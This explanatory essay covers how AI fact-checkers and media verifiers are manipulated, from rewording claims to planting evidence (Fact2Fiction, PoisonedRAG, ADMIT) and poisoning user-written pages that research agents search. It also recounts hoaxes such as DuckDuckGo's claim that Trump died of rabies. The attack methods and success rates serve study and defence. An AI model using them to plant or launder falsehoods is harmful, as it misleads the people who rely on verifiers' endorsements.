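# AI verifiers that vouch for falsehoods: how they are manipulated and how they could be held to account

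## What AI verifiers do and what it means to capture one

An AI verifier is a system that judges whether a claim, image, document or program is true, authentic or safe. Such systems answer questions under social media posts, draft fact-checks, examine photographs for traces of AI generation and scan software for malicious code. A positive judgement amounts to an endorsement, whether it is a label, a sentence in a chat window or a cryptographic signature. A relying party is a person or program that acts on the endorsement without repeating the check, and the purpose of a verifier is to save them that work. An adversary who obtains an endorsement for a falsehood therefore gains the verifier's credibility for it as well as publicity.

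Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites and software makers, have faced this problem for much longer. Attackers have tricked some of them and broken into others, including the Dutch firm DigiNotar in 2011. The industry responded with public logs, procedures for withdrawing an endorsement and, in bad cases, expulsion of the authority. Which of these remedies suit AI verifiers depends on how the verifiers reach a verdict and where someone could interfere with them.

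### Three verifiers

On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, posts an answer underneath. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. The median answer arrived in 59 seconds. Grok gave a plain true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample. It called 51.4% of those true, though the share that were actually true may differ. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred to unnamed reports or searches, which gave readers little to start from if they wanted to repeat the check.

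A fact-checking pipeline splits the work into separate steps. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe one they built for Community Notes, X's scheme in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The pipeline takes a post that users have flagged, searches the web and X, assesses whether the evidence justifies a note, writes one, filters out weak drafts and submits the rest for rating. Over three months it produced 1,614 notes, and raters on the left, on the right and in the centre marked them helpful more often than human-written notes. X's own Community Writer operates on a far larger scale. It produced 52% of the notes that reached public display in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community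 Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

Tools that check photographs often look for marks placed in the file earlier. OpenAI's public checker looks for Content Credentials (the C2PA standard), which attach a signed record of origin and edits to a media file, and for SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google. The checker covers only media from OpenAI's own products, so a fake from another company's generator can come back with no signal, and a hurried user may well take that as proof that the picture is real. Google's own detector, which opened to all users on 7 October 2026, as Simons reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026), recognises watermarks from several companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Content Credentials can also support a verdict that a photograph is genuine, because they document the history of non-AI content too,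 according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

### The stages of a check

These systems look different but go through much the same stages. The system reads the claim, finds evidence, checks the claim against it and publishes a verdict, and then somebody relies on that verdict. For a photograph, most of the evidence is in the file itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways of interfering with this process and counts 53 attack techniques in the research literature.

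Most of them, 38, target the claim. An adversary who controls the claim's wording can disrupt every later step while leaving the meaning roughly intact. One technique misdirects the search for evidence by replacing a specific name with a generic term, such as "Harvard University" with "university". Another rewrites formal claims in chatty language, which alone cut the share of relevant documents found by one search component from 90% to 72.2%.

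In another 13 techniques, the adversary changes the evidence rather than the claim, by editing, removing or adding documents where the system will search. This is called evidence poisoning. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write passages supporting a chosen false claim, and the fact-checking model then tended to classify the claim as supported.

The judging stage has weaknesses even when nobody has tampered with the claim or the evidence. Fact-checking models in this research usually choose among the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Models trained on FEVER, a standard collection of claims and evidence, learned a shortcut. Certain phrases in the claims, such as "did not", tended to appear with certain verdicts in the training data, so the models could often guess the verdict without using the evidence. When researchers tested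 them on new pairs of claim and evidence that broke this pattern, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, to below 60%.

Many systems publish reasons for their verdicts, which help readers check the verdicts but also help attackers manipulate later ones. An attack named Fact2Fiction imitates the way the target system divides a claim into smaller claims, uses the system's published justifications to work out which evidence its verdicts relied on, and fabricates evidence for each part. According to Liu and colleagues, it succeeded against two of the most advanced fact-checking agents of the time. Someone who takes over the verifier's account or signing key can also publish any verdict without deceiving the model, though this cruder route is outside the survey's scope.

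Capturing a verifier is worth an attacker's effort because people and programs rely on its verdicts. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States, in which AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* announced that developers could build the company's media checks into their own software, which could then use the verdicts without anyone looking at the picture.

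Liu and colleagues found published defences against only 13 of the 53 techniques: ten of those that alter claims, two of those that alter evidence, and one that uses matched pairs. Their figures need some care, since many of the experiments used models that are now several generations old. A misspelling that misled those models would probably not mislead a current one. But any system that reads claims from strangers and searches an open web still has the same entry points.

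### Error, evasion and capture

A verifier can fail without an adversary. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several AI chatbots had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images, both before and after it had published articles on the same material. Verifiers can also wrongly flag images as AI-made. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians who had posted them denied it, and Google updated the tool. Both cases look like accidental errors, as nobody is known to have steered the systems towards those answers.

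Evasion means that a falsehood goes unflagged, because the verifier either says nothing or returns a verdict of "not enough information". This is easy for an adversary to achieve. In Wack and Warren's data, only 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false carried a displayed Community Note. That figure covers all such posts, whether or not the people who wrote them tried to avoid a note. An unflagged falsehood leaves readers in about the same position as before the verifier existed, or perhaps somewhat worse if they assume that somebody has checked it.

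In capture, the verifier endorses a falsehood chosen by an adversary who has deceived it or broken into it. Similar techniques can be used for evasion and for capture. An adversary can evade the verifier by paraphrasing the evidence so that the crucial sentence drops out, which changes the verdict from "refuted" to "not enough information". Planting passages that support the falsehood changes the verdict to "supported", which is capture. The falsehood may also be an accusation that something genuine is fake. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes attacks that make synthetic media appear authentic and attacks that make authentic media appear synthetic. A politician could use the second kind to disown a genuine recording.

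An outsider often cannot tell from a single wrong verdict whether the verifier made an honest error or was captured. Across many verdicts, honest errors occur where the system happens to be weak, while captured verdicts occur where an adversary has something to gain.

### What an endorsement is worth

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 claims, half of them false. (The even split is not far from the proportions in Grok's verdicts.) The verifier endorses 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones:

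- true claims endorsed: 500 × 0.95 = 475
- false claims endorsed: 500 × 0.05 = 25
- share of endorsed claims that are true: 475 ÷ (475 + 25) = 95%

Now an attacker picks 50 of the false claims and gets 60% of them endorsed. That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the verifier gives the verdict the attacker wants. The other 450 false claims fare as before:

- false claims endorsed through the attack: 50 × 0.60 = 30
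- other false claims endorsed: 450 × 0.05 = 22.5
- share of endorsed claims that are true: 475 ÷ (475 + 30 + 22.5) ≈ 90%

Overall accuracy, which also counts the false claims that the verifier correctly declines to endorse, falls from 95% to about 92%. An operator who saw those numbers might think that month's claims were harder to check than usual.

The relying party's position is much worse than the averages suggest. Suppose someone meets a claim on a subject the attacker cares about, thinks it as likely true as false, and knows that if it is false the attacker has been at work on it. How far should an endorsement move that person? The answer depends on how much more often the verifier endorses true claims than false ones. Ordinarily the ratio is 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. With the attacker's methods in play the ratio is 0.95 to 0.60, or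 about 1.6 to 1:

- probability that the endorsed claim is true: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

So the endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 61%. If the attack succeeded 95% of the time, the endorsement would provide no information.

A smaller attack is even harder to detect from average accuracy. If the attacker promotes five false claims instead of 50, the share of endorsed claims that are true falls by only half a point, to about 94.5%. But an endorsement of a claim within the attacker's reach is worth just as little as in the larger attack.

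The 60% is an assumption, and real attackers may do much worse. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, though AI summaries above search results did less well. The verifier's 95% is also an assumption, and it may be hard to define for contested posts. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

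Testing from outside has the same limitation. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots a fixed set of questions every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and some were out of date. A test like this is good at catching outdated facts and inconsistency, but it would miss an attacker who had captured the answer to a question outside the graded set.

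### Certificates and the people who police them

The corresponding system for websites uses a few ideas from cryptography. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives an entirely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

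A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer gives to everyone. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and applies the private key to it. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches the file. This shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file's contents are true.

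A public key alone doesn't show who owns it. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website, company or device. The certificate authority (CA) checks who the applicant is and signs the certificate. For a website, the CA usually tests whether the applicant controls the web address. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks the CA's signature and the name on the certificate, without investigating the bank again. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs to trust through their root programs, which keep the list of CAs that the software accepts and can remove a CA from it. Together, the keys, certificates, CAs and the software that trusts them are called the public key infrastructure (PKI).

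Other roles developed around the CAs. Transparency logs are public lists of certificates, built so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. Monitors check these logs for certificates that should not exist, and auditors examine the CAs' practices. Revocation is the announcement, before a certificate expires, that it no longer deserves trust.

AI verifiers have counterparts to only some of these roles. Grok's replies are public, but 11.5% of the posts that users had asked about were no longer available when Wack and Warren collected their data, so the record has gaps that a transparency log would expose. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* introduced a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests, along with Grok's median reply. The closest counterpart to a root program is X's admission procedure for AI note writers. As Miller and colleagues describe it, a new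 writer must show that its links work, that its notes are not abusive and that they address the post's claims without opinion, but no test measures whether the notes are true. After admission, volunteers' ratings determine how many notes the writer may submit each day. Empty cells below mark roles with no counterpart.

| PKI role | Chatbots and photo checkers | AI note writers on X |
|---|---|---|
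| Certificate authority | Grok; the photo checkers | The Community Writer and its rivals |
| Certificate | An answer or a result on screen | A displayed note |
| Relying party | Readers; programs that use the result | Readers of X |
| Root program | | X's admission tests and quotas |
| Transparency log | Grok's public replies, with gaps | Public data on notes and ratings |
| Monitor | Indicator's dashboard, for Grok only | Researchers who use the public data |
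| Auditor | Full Fact's benchmark, outside any formal scheme | |
| Revocation | | Deletion, but of notes not yet on display |

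## Planting false evidence where the verifier looks

Many AI verifiers search the web before they judge a claim, because a model's training cannot cover this week's news. That search also lets an adversary manipulate the verifier without access to the model. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a claim that a new Food Bill in New Zealand bans gardening. An advanced verifier first breaks the claim into smaller questions, such as whether the bill mentions gardening and how the public reacted to it. It turns each question into search queries and keeps the first few pages of the ranked results. A language model reads those pages, answers the questions and combines the answers into a verdict, usually with a paragraph of reasons.

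The ranking depends largely on relevance. Many research systems convert each query and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts on the same subject get similar lists, and then pick the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This calculation doesn't measure truth, so a false passage on the right subject can rank as high as a true one, or higher if its author has guessed the query.

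For evidence poisoning to work, the planted text has to reach a place that the verifier searches, rank among the few passages it reads, and change the model's verdict despite any other evidence retrieved. The chances at each step multiply, so a planted page with an even chance at each of the three succeeds one time in eight. Laboratory attacks often skip the first step by putting the text directly into the evidence store, so their success rates may overstate how often the attack would work in practice.

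However, even a small amount of planted text can make up most of what the verifier reads. In one test by He and colleagues, the attackers added passages equal to 1% of the genuine evidence, and these made up about 65% of what the verifier retrieved.

### Using the verifier's reasons against it

In 2022, Du, Bosselut and Manning described attacks that fed automated fact-checkers machine-written disinformation as evidence. A later attack, PoisonedRAG, attached the claim to each planted passage to make the passage rank higher. Both attacks targeted the claim as a whole, and verifiers that split claims into parts are harder to mislead this way.

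One claim that He and colleagues discuss is that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker using PoisonedRAG would plant passages in which friends of Connery confirm the letter. But a verifier that splits the claim into parts also checks what kind of source first published the story, and the planted passages have no bearing on that. It finds that the letter came from Scoopertino, a satirical website, and rejects the claim.

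Their own attack, Fact2Fiction, first collects the verifier's published reasons for its verdict, then plants evidence for every part of the claim. In the gardening example, the verifier had explained that the bill put minor limits on community gardening but left people free to grow food for themselves. A planted passage that only asserted a ban would not rebut that point, so the attack produces passages about registration rules that would burden people growing food at home. The attacker can also tell from the reasons which of the smaller questions decided the verdict, and concentrate the planted passages on those.

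He and colleagues tested the attack on two systems, DEFAME and InFact, with claims from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from 50 fact-checking organisations. They used only claims that the system had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim came with a fixed store of evidence from earlier web searches, averaging about 823 items, and the system read the five items closest to each query. They added roughly eight to 66 short passages to that store, an increase of 1% to 8%. An attack counted as successful only if it reversed the verdict from "refuted" to "supported" or the other way round, so the success rates below combine endorsements of false claims with rejections of true ones.

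| System and amount planted | Attack in the style of Du and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, 1% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME, 8% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact, 1% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| InFact, 8% | 43.4% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

The paper reports gains over PoisonedRAG of 8.9% to 21.2%, but these are percentage points, and the relative gain is larger. On DEFAME with 8% planted, Fact2Fiction reversed 50% more verdicts than PoisonedRAG. Much of this gain depended on anticipating the verifier's queries. When He and colleagues removed that step, the success rate in the same setting fell from 63.6% to 49.4%.

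The published reasons helped the attacker most when it could plant only a few passages. On InFact with 1% planted, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time when it used the reasons to decide which questions to target, and 33.6% when it spread the passages evenly. This 12.4-point gain was the largest from the reasons in any of the tests. Using the reasons to decide what to write in the passages added only 2.6 points in the same setting. With 8% planted, the gain from choosing targets shrank to three points, presumably because the attacker could then cover every question.

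The effect matters in practice because an attacker on the open web can usually plant only a limited number of passages. But it is a weak argument for hiding the verifier's reasons. The attack that spread its passages evenly still reversed a third of the verdicts, and hiding the reasons would deprive readers of a way to check the verifier and leave little worth storing in a verdict record.

He and colleagues conclude that current defences are ineffective, which seems too harsh on one of them, a filter that discards tight clusters of similar passages. Fact2Fiction passages tend to resemble one another, though less than PoisonedRAG passages do. With 1% planted, the filter cut the success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. Rewording the claim before checking it helped much less. Screening for unnatural language looked hopeless, because the planted passages read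 about as naturally as genuine ones.

### When credible evidence is there too

When most of the passages a model reads are planted, it has little else to go on. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted text still prevails when the model also reads credible evidence. The attack first searches the web for the genuine evidence that a verifier would probably find. It gives this evidence and a draft of the false passage to a stand-in verifier, and a language model revises the draft until the stand-in reverses its verdict. In a sample of 100 claims, the attack succeeded on 65 within five rounds, including 41 that needed no revision, at an average cost of about 1.3 US cents per successful passage.

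Wu and colleagues ran the attack against 11 language models, with 100 claims from each of four collections covering general knowledge, health, science and climate. They planted between one and five passages per claim, and the verifier read either five or ten. They report an average success rate of 86% with planted passages making up less than one in a million of the whole collection of passages, most of which the model never reads. Success rates near 86% came when the attackers planted five passages and the verifier read five, so every passage it read could be a planted one.

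The tests in which the verifier read ten passages are more informative, because at least half of the passages had to be genuine. With five planted, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against openly available models, 67% against models built for step-by-step reasoning and 65% against commercial ones. With one planted, OpenAI's GPT-4o reversed between 21% of its verdicts (on health claims) and 48% (on scientific ones). With five, it reversed between 59% and 82%. Genuine evidence protects the verifier, but not in proportion to its quantity, since one planted passage in ten would have little effect if the model simply counted passages.

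The planted passage has an advantage because its author wrote it to explain away the genuine evidence, which was written earlier and for other purposes and so contains no reply. A sample passage in the paper also opens with a false attribution to the news agency Reuters. The models in these tests judged only the text, without the publisher, web address or date, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A verifier that looked up whether Reuters had published the story might have rejected the passage.

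The models sometimes gave the verdict that the attacker wanted but, in their reasons, expressed doubts about the evidence. A careful reader might notice these doubts, but a program that reads only the verdict would not.

Several obvious remedies worked poorly. Judging each passage separately and taking a majority vote often made the attack more successful. A classifier trained to recognise fake news accepted nearly all the planted passages as real. Letting the model search repeatedly and reconsider did not solve the problem either. The attack's success rate rose from between 37% and 65% to between 88% and 94% as the attackers planted more passages. All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably be more suspicious of a passage that contradicts everything else. But even a better model would still have difficulty weighing anonymous texts against one another.

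### A sentence on a page that anyone can edit

Neither of these experiments shows how an attacker would get text onto a page that a search returns. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, start from pages that searches already return and anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report citing sources. These agents make recommendations more often than they check claims, but a recommendation is also an endorsement, and the search works in much the same way for both tasks.

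Zhang and colleagues found that the searches of agents that run dozens of them overlap a good deal, even though nobody can predict the queries. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents, and between 17% and 23% of the pages returned were from platforms where users write the content. For one agent, the same YouTube video came up for all 11 questions comparing household products. An attacker can find pages that recur like this by trying a few searches.

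The researchers did not post anything. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words, promoting something fictitious, to the excerpt from one frequently returned page. If the search did not return that page, the agent never saw the words. The results therefore separate the chance that the page comes up from the chance that the model then uses it:

| Agent | Searches returned the page | Report named the planted item, given that they did | All reports naming the item |
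|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's abstract highlights the middle column, but the last column, which is the product of the other two, shows the risk to a user who asks one of these questions. Adding the words to three pages instead of one raised those figures to between 33% and 46%. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short excerpts, between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the item, even though a planted comment made up at most 4% of the text they retrieved.

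The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. Whenever STORM's searches returned the altered page on roadside assistance, its report recommended the fictitious company. It never recommended an unknown cryptocurrency, even when the altered page came up. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more cautious about unfamiliar investments. For weight-loss supplements, the attack had little opportunity to work because few user-written pages came up repeatedly, perhaps because health authorities' sites dominate the results.

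Other questions about supplements were less safe. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit reported that they were already seeing such attempts and had changed their rules. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from similar forums. Co-STORM's report recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of cases.

An operator could exclude user-written pages. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would sacrifice too much useful experience, but the loss they measured was small: average quality fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They think the scale misses much of what readers value in first-hand accounts, and they may be right. Commercial products already differ in how much they use these pages: user-written platforms supplied 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers did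 not attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web.

These experiments assume that the planted words survive moderation and reach the search engine's index. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that this can be easy.

### The rabies story and the hot-dog champion

In June 2026, a user typed "when did trump die of rabies" into the search engine DuckDuckGo. Its Search Assist feature, which places an AI-written answer above the search results, gave the date as 7 June. It added that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, though both men were alive.

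The story grew out of a running joke on Reddit. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that members of the forum r/poisonai post absurdities in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, and that a favourite was the false claim that Vance had died of rabies. The forum had started in January and had about 45,000 members. WKNA49, a website that looked like a local broadcaster in West Virginia, then published an article extending the story to Donald Trump. It said Vance had bitten Trump to give him superpowers, on the advice of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

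Search Assist cited that article. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist also cited an ABC News report that did not mention Trump and was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and planned further updates.

This is a fairly clear example of laundering. A joke on a forum became an article on what looked like a news site, and then a search engine's answer with two links underneath, one to a national broadcaster. The disguise also worked on people. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* explained the hoax but described WKNA49 as "an official news channel".

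Dellinger partly excuses DuckDuckGo because its AI tools run on other companies' models, but the design of Search Assist probably mattered at least as much. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that the feature writes a brief answer from web content and always links to one or two sources. In this case, one linked page was false and the other was irrelevant. If the model had no other evidence, nothing it retrieved contradicted the story. A president's death would be on every front page, so the model should still have treated the lack of such coverage as evidence against the story. None of the experiments above tested a verifier that does this.

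In the other incident, from February 2026, a BBC reporter tested how little it takes to plant a false claim by publishing a single blog post that said he was a world-champion hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours, according to Myle in *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*. Presumably nobody else had written about his hot-dog eating, so the post had no competing sources to outrank or rebut.

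### Why chatbots did better against propaganda

A test by NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots mostly resisted false narratives from governments. Huo reports that the researchers chose 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots in mid-July.

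The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. They also failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results.

The AI summaries shown above search results did worse, and their results varied by product. Google's debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed on most of those for which it produced a summary, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

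Full Fact's results, published in August, were less favourable. The charity's staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their fact-check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Without the total number of questions, we cannot calculate an error rate to compare with NPR's three-quarters. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted as real an AI-generated photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight.

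Most of those errors didn't involve planted evidence either. In one that did involve bad sources, a Gemini model correctly found no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then claimed, with links to fake news articles, that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs.

Both companies that responded objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims. However, Full Fact's articles on those claims were already online when Google ran that check.

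That difference in timing is probably the main explanation. Full Fact's list contains 33 errors from before its articles appeared and six from after. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window answered correctly once the article was out. Full Fact asked the same models the same question both times, so this is better evidence than comparing two separate tests, though the models or the search results could have changed for other reasons. Some of NPR's narratives had been circulating for seven months by July, which gave fact-checkers plenty of time to reply.

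NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* makes the same point about the company's audits, which test claims in the month they are spreading. As debunks appear, chatbots begin to cite them. In a working paper that Huo cites, Morgan Wack likewise found that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the ADMIT results, too, GPT-4o resisted far more often when one passage in ten was planted than when five were.

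False evidence is easier to plant when few reliable pages address the particular claim, even if its subject is famous. Few people receive more coverage than Donald Trump, but until the hoax spread, hardly anyone had reason to write that he had not died of rabies. Researchers call a subject with few such pages a data void, and propagandists can create one by inventing a name. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in a missile strike on Ukraine. No such pilot existed, so a search for his name would find little besides the false reports.

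Leading questions do not seem to explain the contrast, because half of NPR's questions presupposed something false, just as the query about Trump presupposed his death. Models' ability to judge the source may explain part of it. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media. The models in the ADMIT tests had no information that would let them draw such a conclusion.

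A forged source can still defeat this kind of judgement. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR's questions also tested the chatbots against a different kind of adversary from the one in the laboratory. The propagandists had spread their stories on websites and social media, where people would see them, and nobody is known to have written the pages to match the chatbots' queries or rebut reasons they had given earlier. Some networks do aim at machines. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week on about 150 sites, apparently to influence search engines and AI models more than human readers. In March 2025,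 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's claims, and Lawfare reports that they repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. The products have improved since, but NPR's better result shows how they handle ordinary propaganda and gives little idea of how they would handle an attack like Fact2Fiction.

A verifier can avoid repeating falsehoods in a data void by declining to answer, and chatbots used to do this often. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, they gave no answer to 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, after they had begun to search the web. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. If the remaining responses were all debunks, their share also rose, from about 51% to 65%.

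Searching therefore increased both the chatbots' correct answers and their wrong ones. A rule to decline answering whenever the only support is one unfamiliar page would have blocked both the rabies story and the hot-dog champion claim. It would also have blocked some true answers, particularly about local events that only one small newspaper had covered.

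## Wording a claim or document so that the verifier misjudges it

An adversary who cannot plant evidence on the web may still control the text under review. Propagandists word their own posts, researchers write their own papers and criminals write their own software packages. This can be enough to mislead an AI verifier, because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text, usually the operator's instructions followed by the claim, the search results and any document under review. Unlike an ordinary program, the model does not keep its instructions separate from the data it processes, so any sentence in the sequence can affect what it does next, including one that the adversary wrote.

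Wording can also mislead a verifier when it contains no instructions. A verifier builds its search queries from the claim, so an unusual phrase can lead it to the wrong pages. The style of a text can also affect how the model judges it. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI regularly passes on misinformation because it relies more on the source* (2026) describes tests, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, of 20 language models. Mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations.

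### Keeping the meaning and changing the form

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a claim until a fact-checker gets it wrong. Some rewrites hamper the search by using rare synonyms or describing a person instead of naming them. Others complicate the reasoning with nested clauses, double negatives or true but irrelevant statements. The system can also turn a simple claim into a chain, so that the verifier has to work out who or what the claim is about before it can check it.

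One language model writes the new version and a stand-in fact-checker with web search judges it. Other components compare the verdicts, check that the meaning has survived and choose the next tactic, for up to ten rounds. The attacker needs no access to the real target during this process. Ou and colleagues applied the attack to 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true, and tested the rewrites on three research systems that search the web:

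| Fact-checker | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Best rate from misspellings and similar tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| The stand-in | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | |

With the claims split almost evenly, guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, so LEMMA and DEFAME ended up little better than that.

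These figures combine false claims judged true with true claims judged false. For HiSS, the precision and recall in the paper are enough to estimate each error separately, but the estimates depend on whether "positive" claims are the true ones or the false ones. The share of false claims that HiSS endorsed rose after the attack from about 17% to 36% if "positive" means true, or from about 29% to 40% if it means false.

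A rewrite counted as a success only if it kept the original meaning. Ou and colleagues used one model to score how similar the rewrite was to the original and another to test whether each implied the other. While refining a claim, the system required a similarity of at least 0.85 and required each version to imply the other. For the final count, they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the versions not contradict each other, but people checked the rewrites that met only this looser standard.

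The check made a large difference. Without it during refinement, the attack reversed 43.3% of the stand-in's verdicts, but nearly half of those reversals came from claims whose meaning had changed too much, leaving valid reversals at 23.1% of verdicts. Even the valid reversals are open to some dispute, because one tactic is to put the claim in conditional or speculative terms, and "this may have happened" is arguably a weaker claim than "this happened".

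The stand-in did so well before the attack partly because it often found a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. A rewrite may therefore succeed just because the claim no longer matches the article that debunks it. This could matter for commercial chatbots too, since they seem to resist a falsehood much better once fact-checkers have responded to it.

Ou and colleagues suggest two defences that they did not test: training verifiers on pairs of original and rewritten claims, and checking the search queries and sources before the model reaches a verdict.

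### Slogans, patriotism and vagueness

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested whether propaganda techniques, which are meant to persuade people, also mislead automated fact-checkers. They had a small language model rewrite claims using techniques such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and deliberate vagueness. Of 23 techniques, they kept the 15 that usually did not change a claim's correct verdict in a sample checked by hand.

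The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a similar collection with longer claims and more evidence, including tables. The verifiers were three language models trained to answer "true" or "false". They judged each claim either with no evidence or with the correct Wikipedia evidence supplied, so that a failed search could not affect the verdict. The table shows how often the attack reversed a correct verdict by one of these models, RoBERTa:

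| Claims and attacker | False judged true, no evidence | False judged true, with evidence | True judged false, no evidence | True judged false, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, random technique | 30.6% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 39.2% |
| FEVEROUS, random technique | 31.8% | 3.9% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| FEVER, most damaging technique | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| FEVEROUS, most damaging technique | 99.7% | 43.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

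A verifier that judges a false claim true has endorsed it, although Leite and colleagues call this kind of error "evasion". The models could only answer true or false. A verifier that could also answer "not enough information" would probably do so in some of these cases, and it would then have failed to flag the falsehood without endorsing it.

When evidence was supplied, rewriting claims with a randomly chosen technique reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER from 94.3% to 76.4%. Most of the new errors were rejections of true claims, which help someone who wants to discredit a true story but do little for someone who wants a lie endorsed. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because a rewrite can add something the evidence doesn't support, such as that everyone is celebrating a song's chart position.

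The most damaging technique had a far worse effect, but these results probably overstate the danger. They depend on an attacker being able to query the verifier with all 15 versions of a claim and pick the most damaging. In the hand-checked sample, the original verdict no longer fit about one rewrite in ten, usually because the rewrite had become too vague to check. If such failures are independent, about 79% of claims have at least one faulty rewrite among their 15 versions (1 − 0.902¹⁵), and an attacker looking for the most damaging version would often choose a faulty one.

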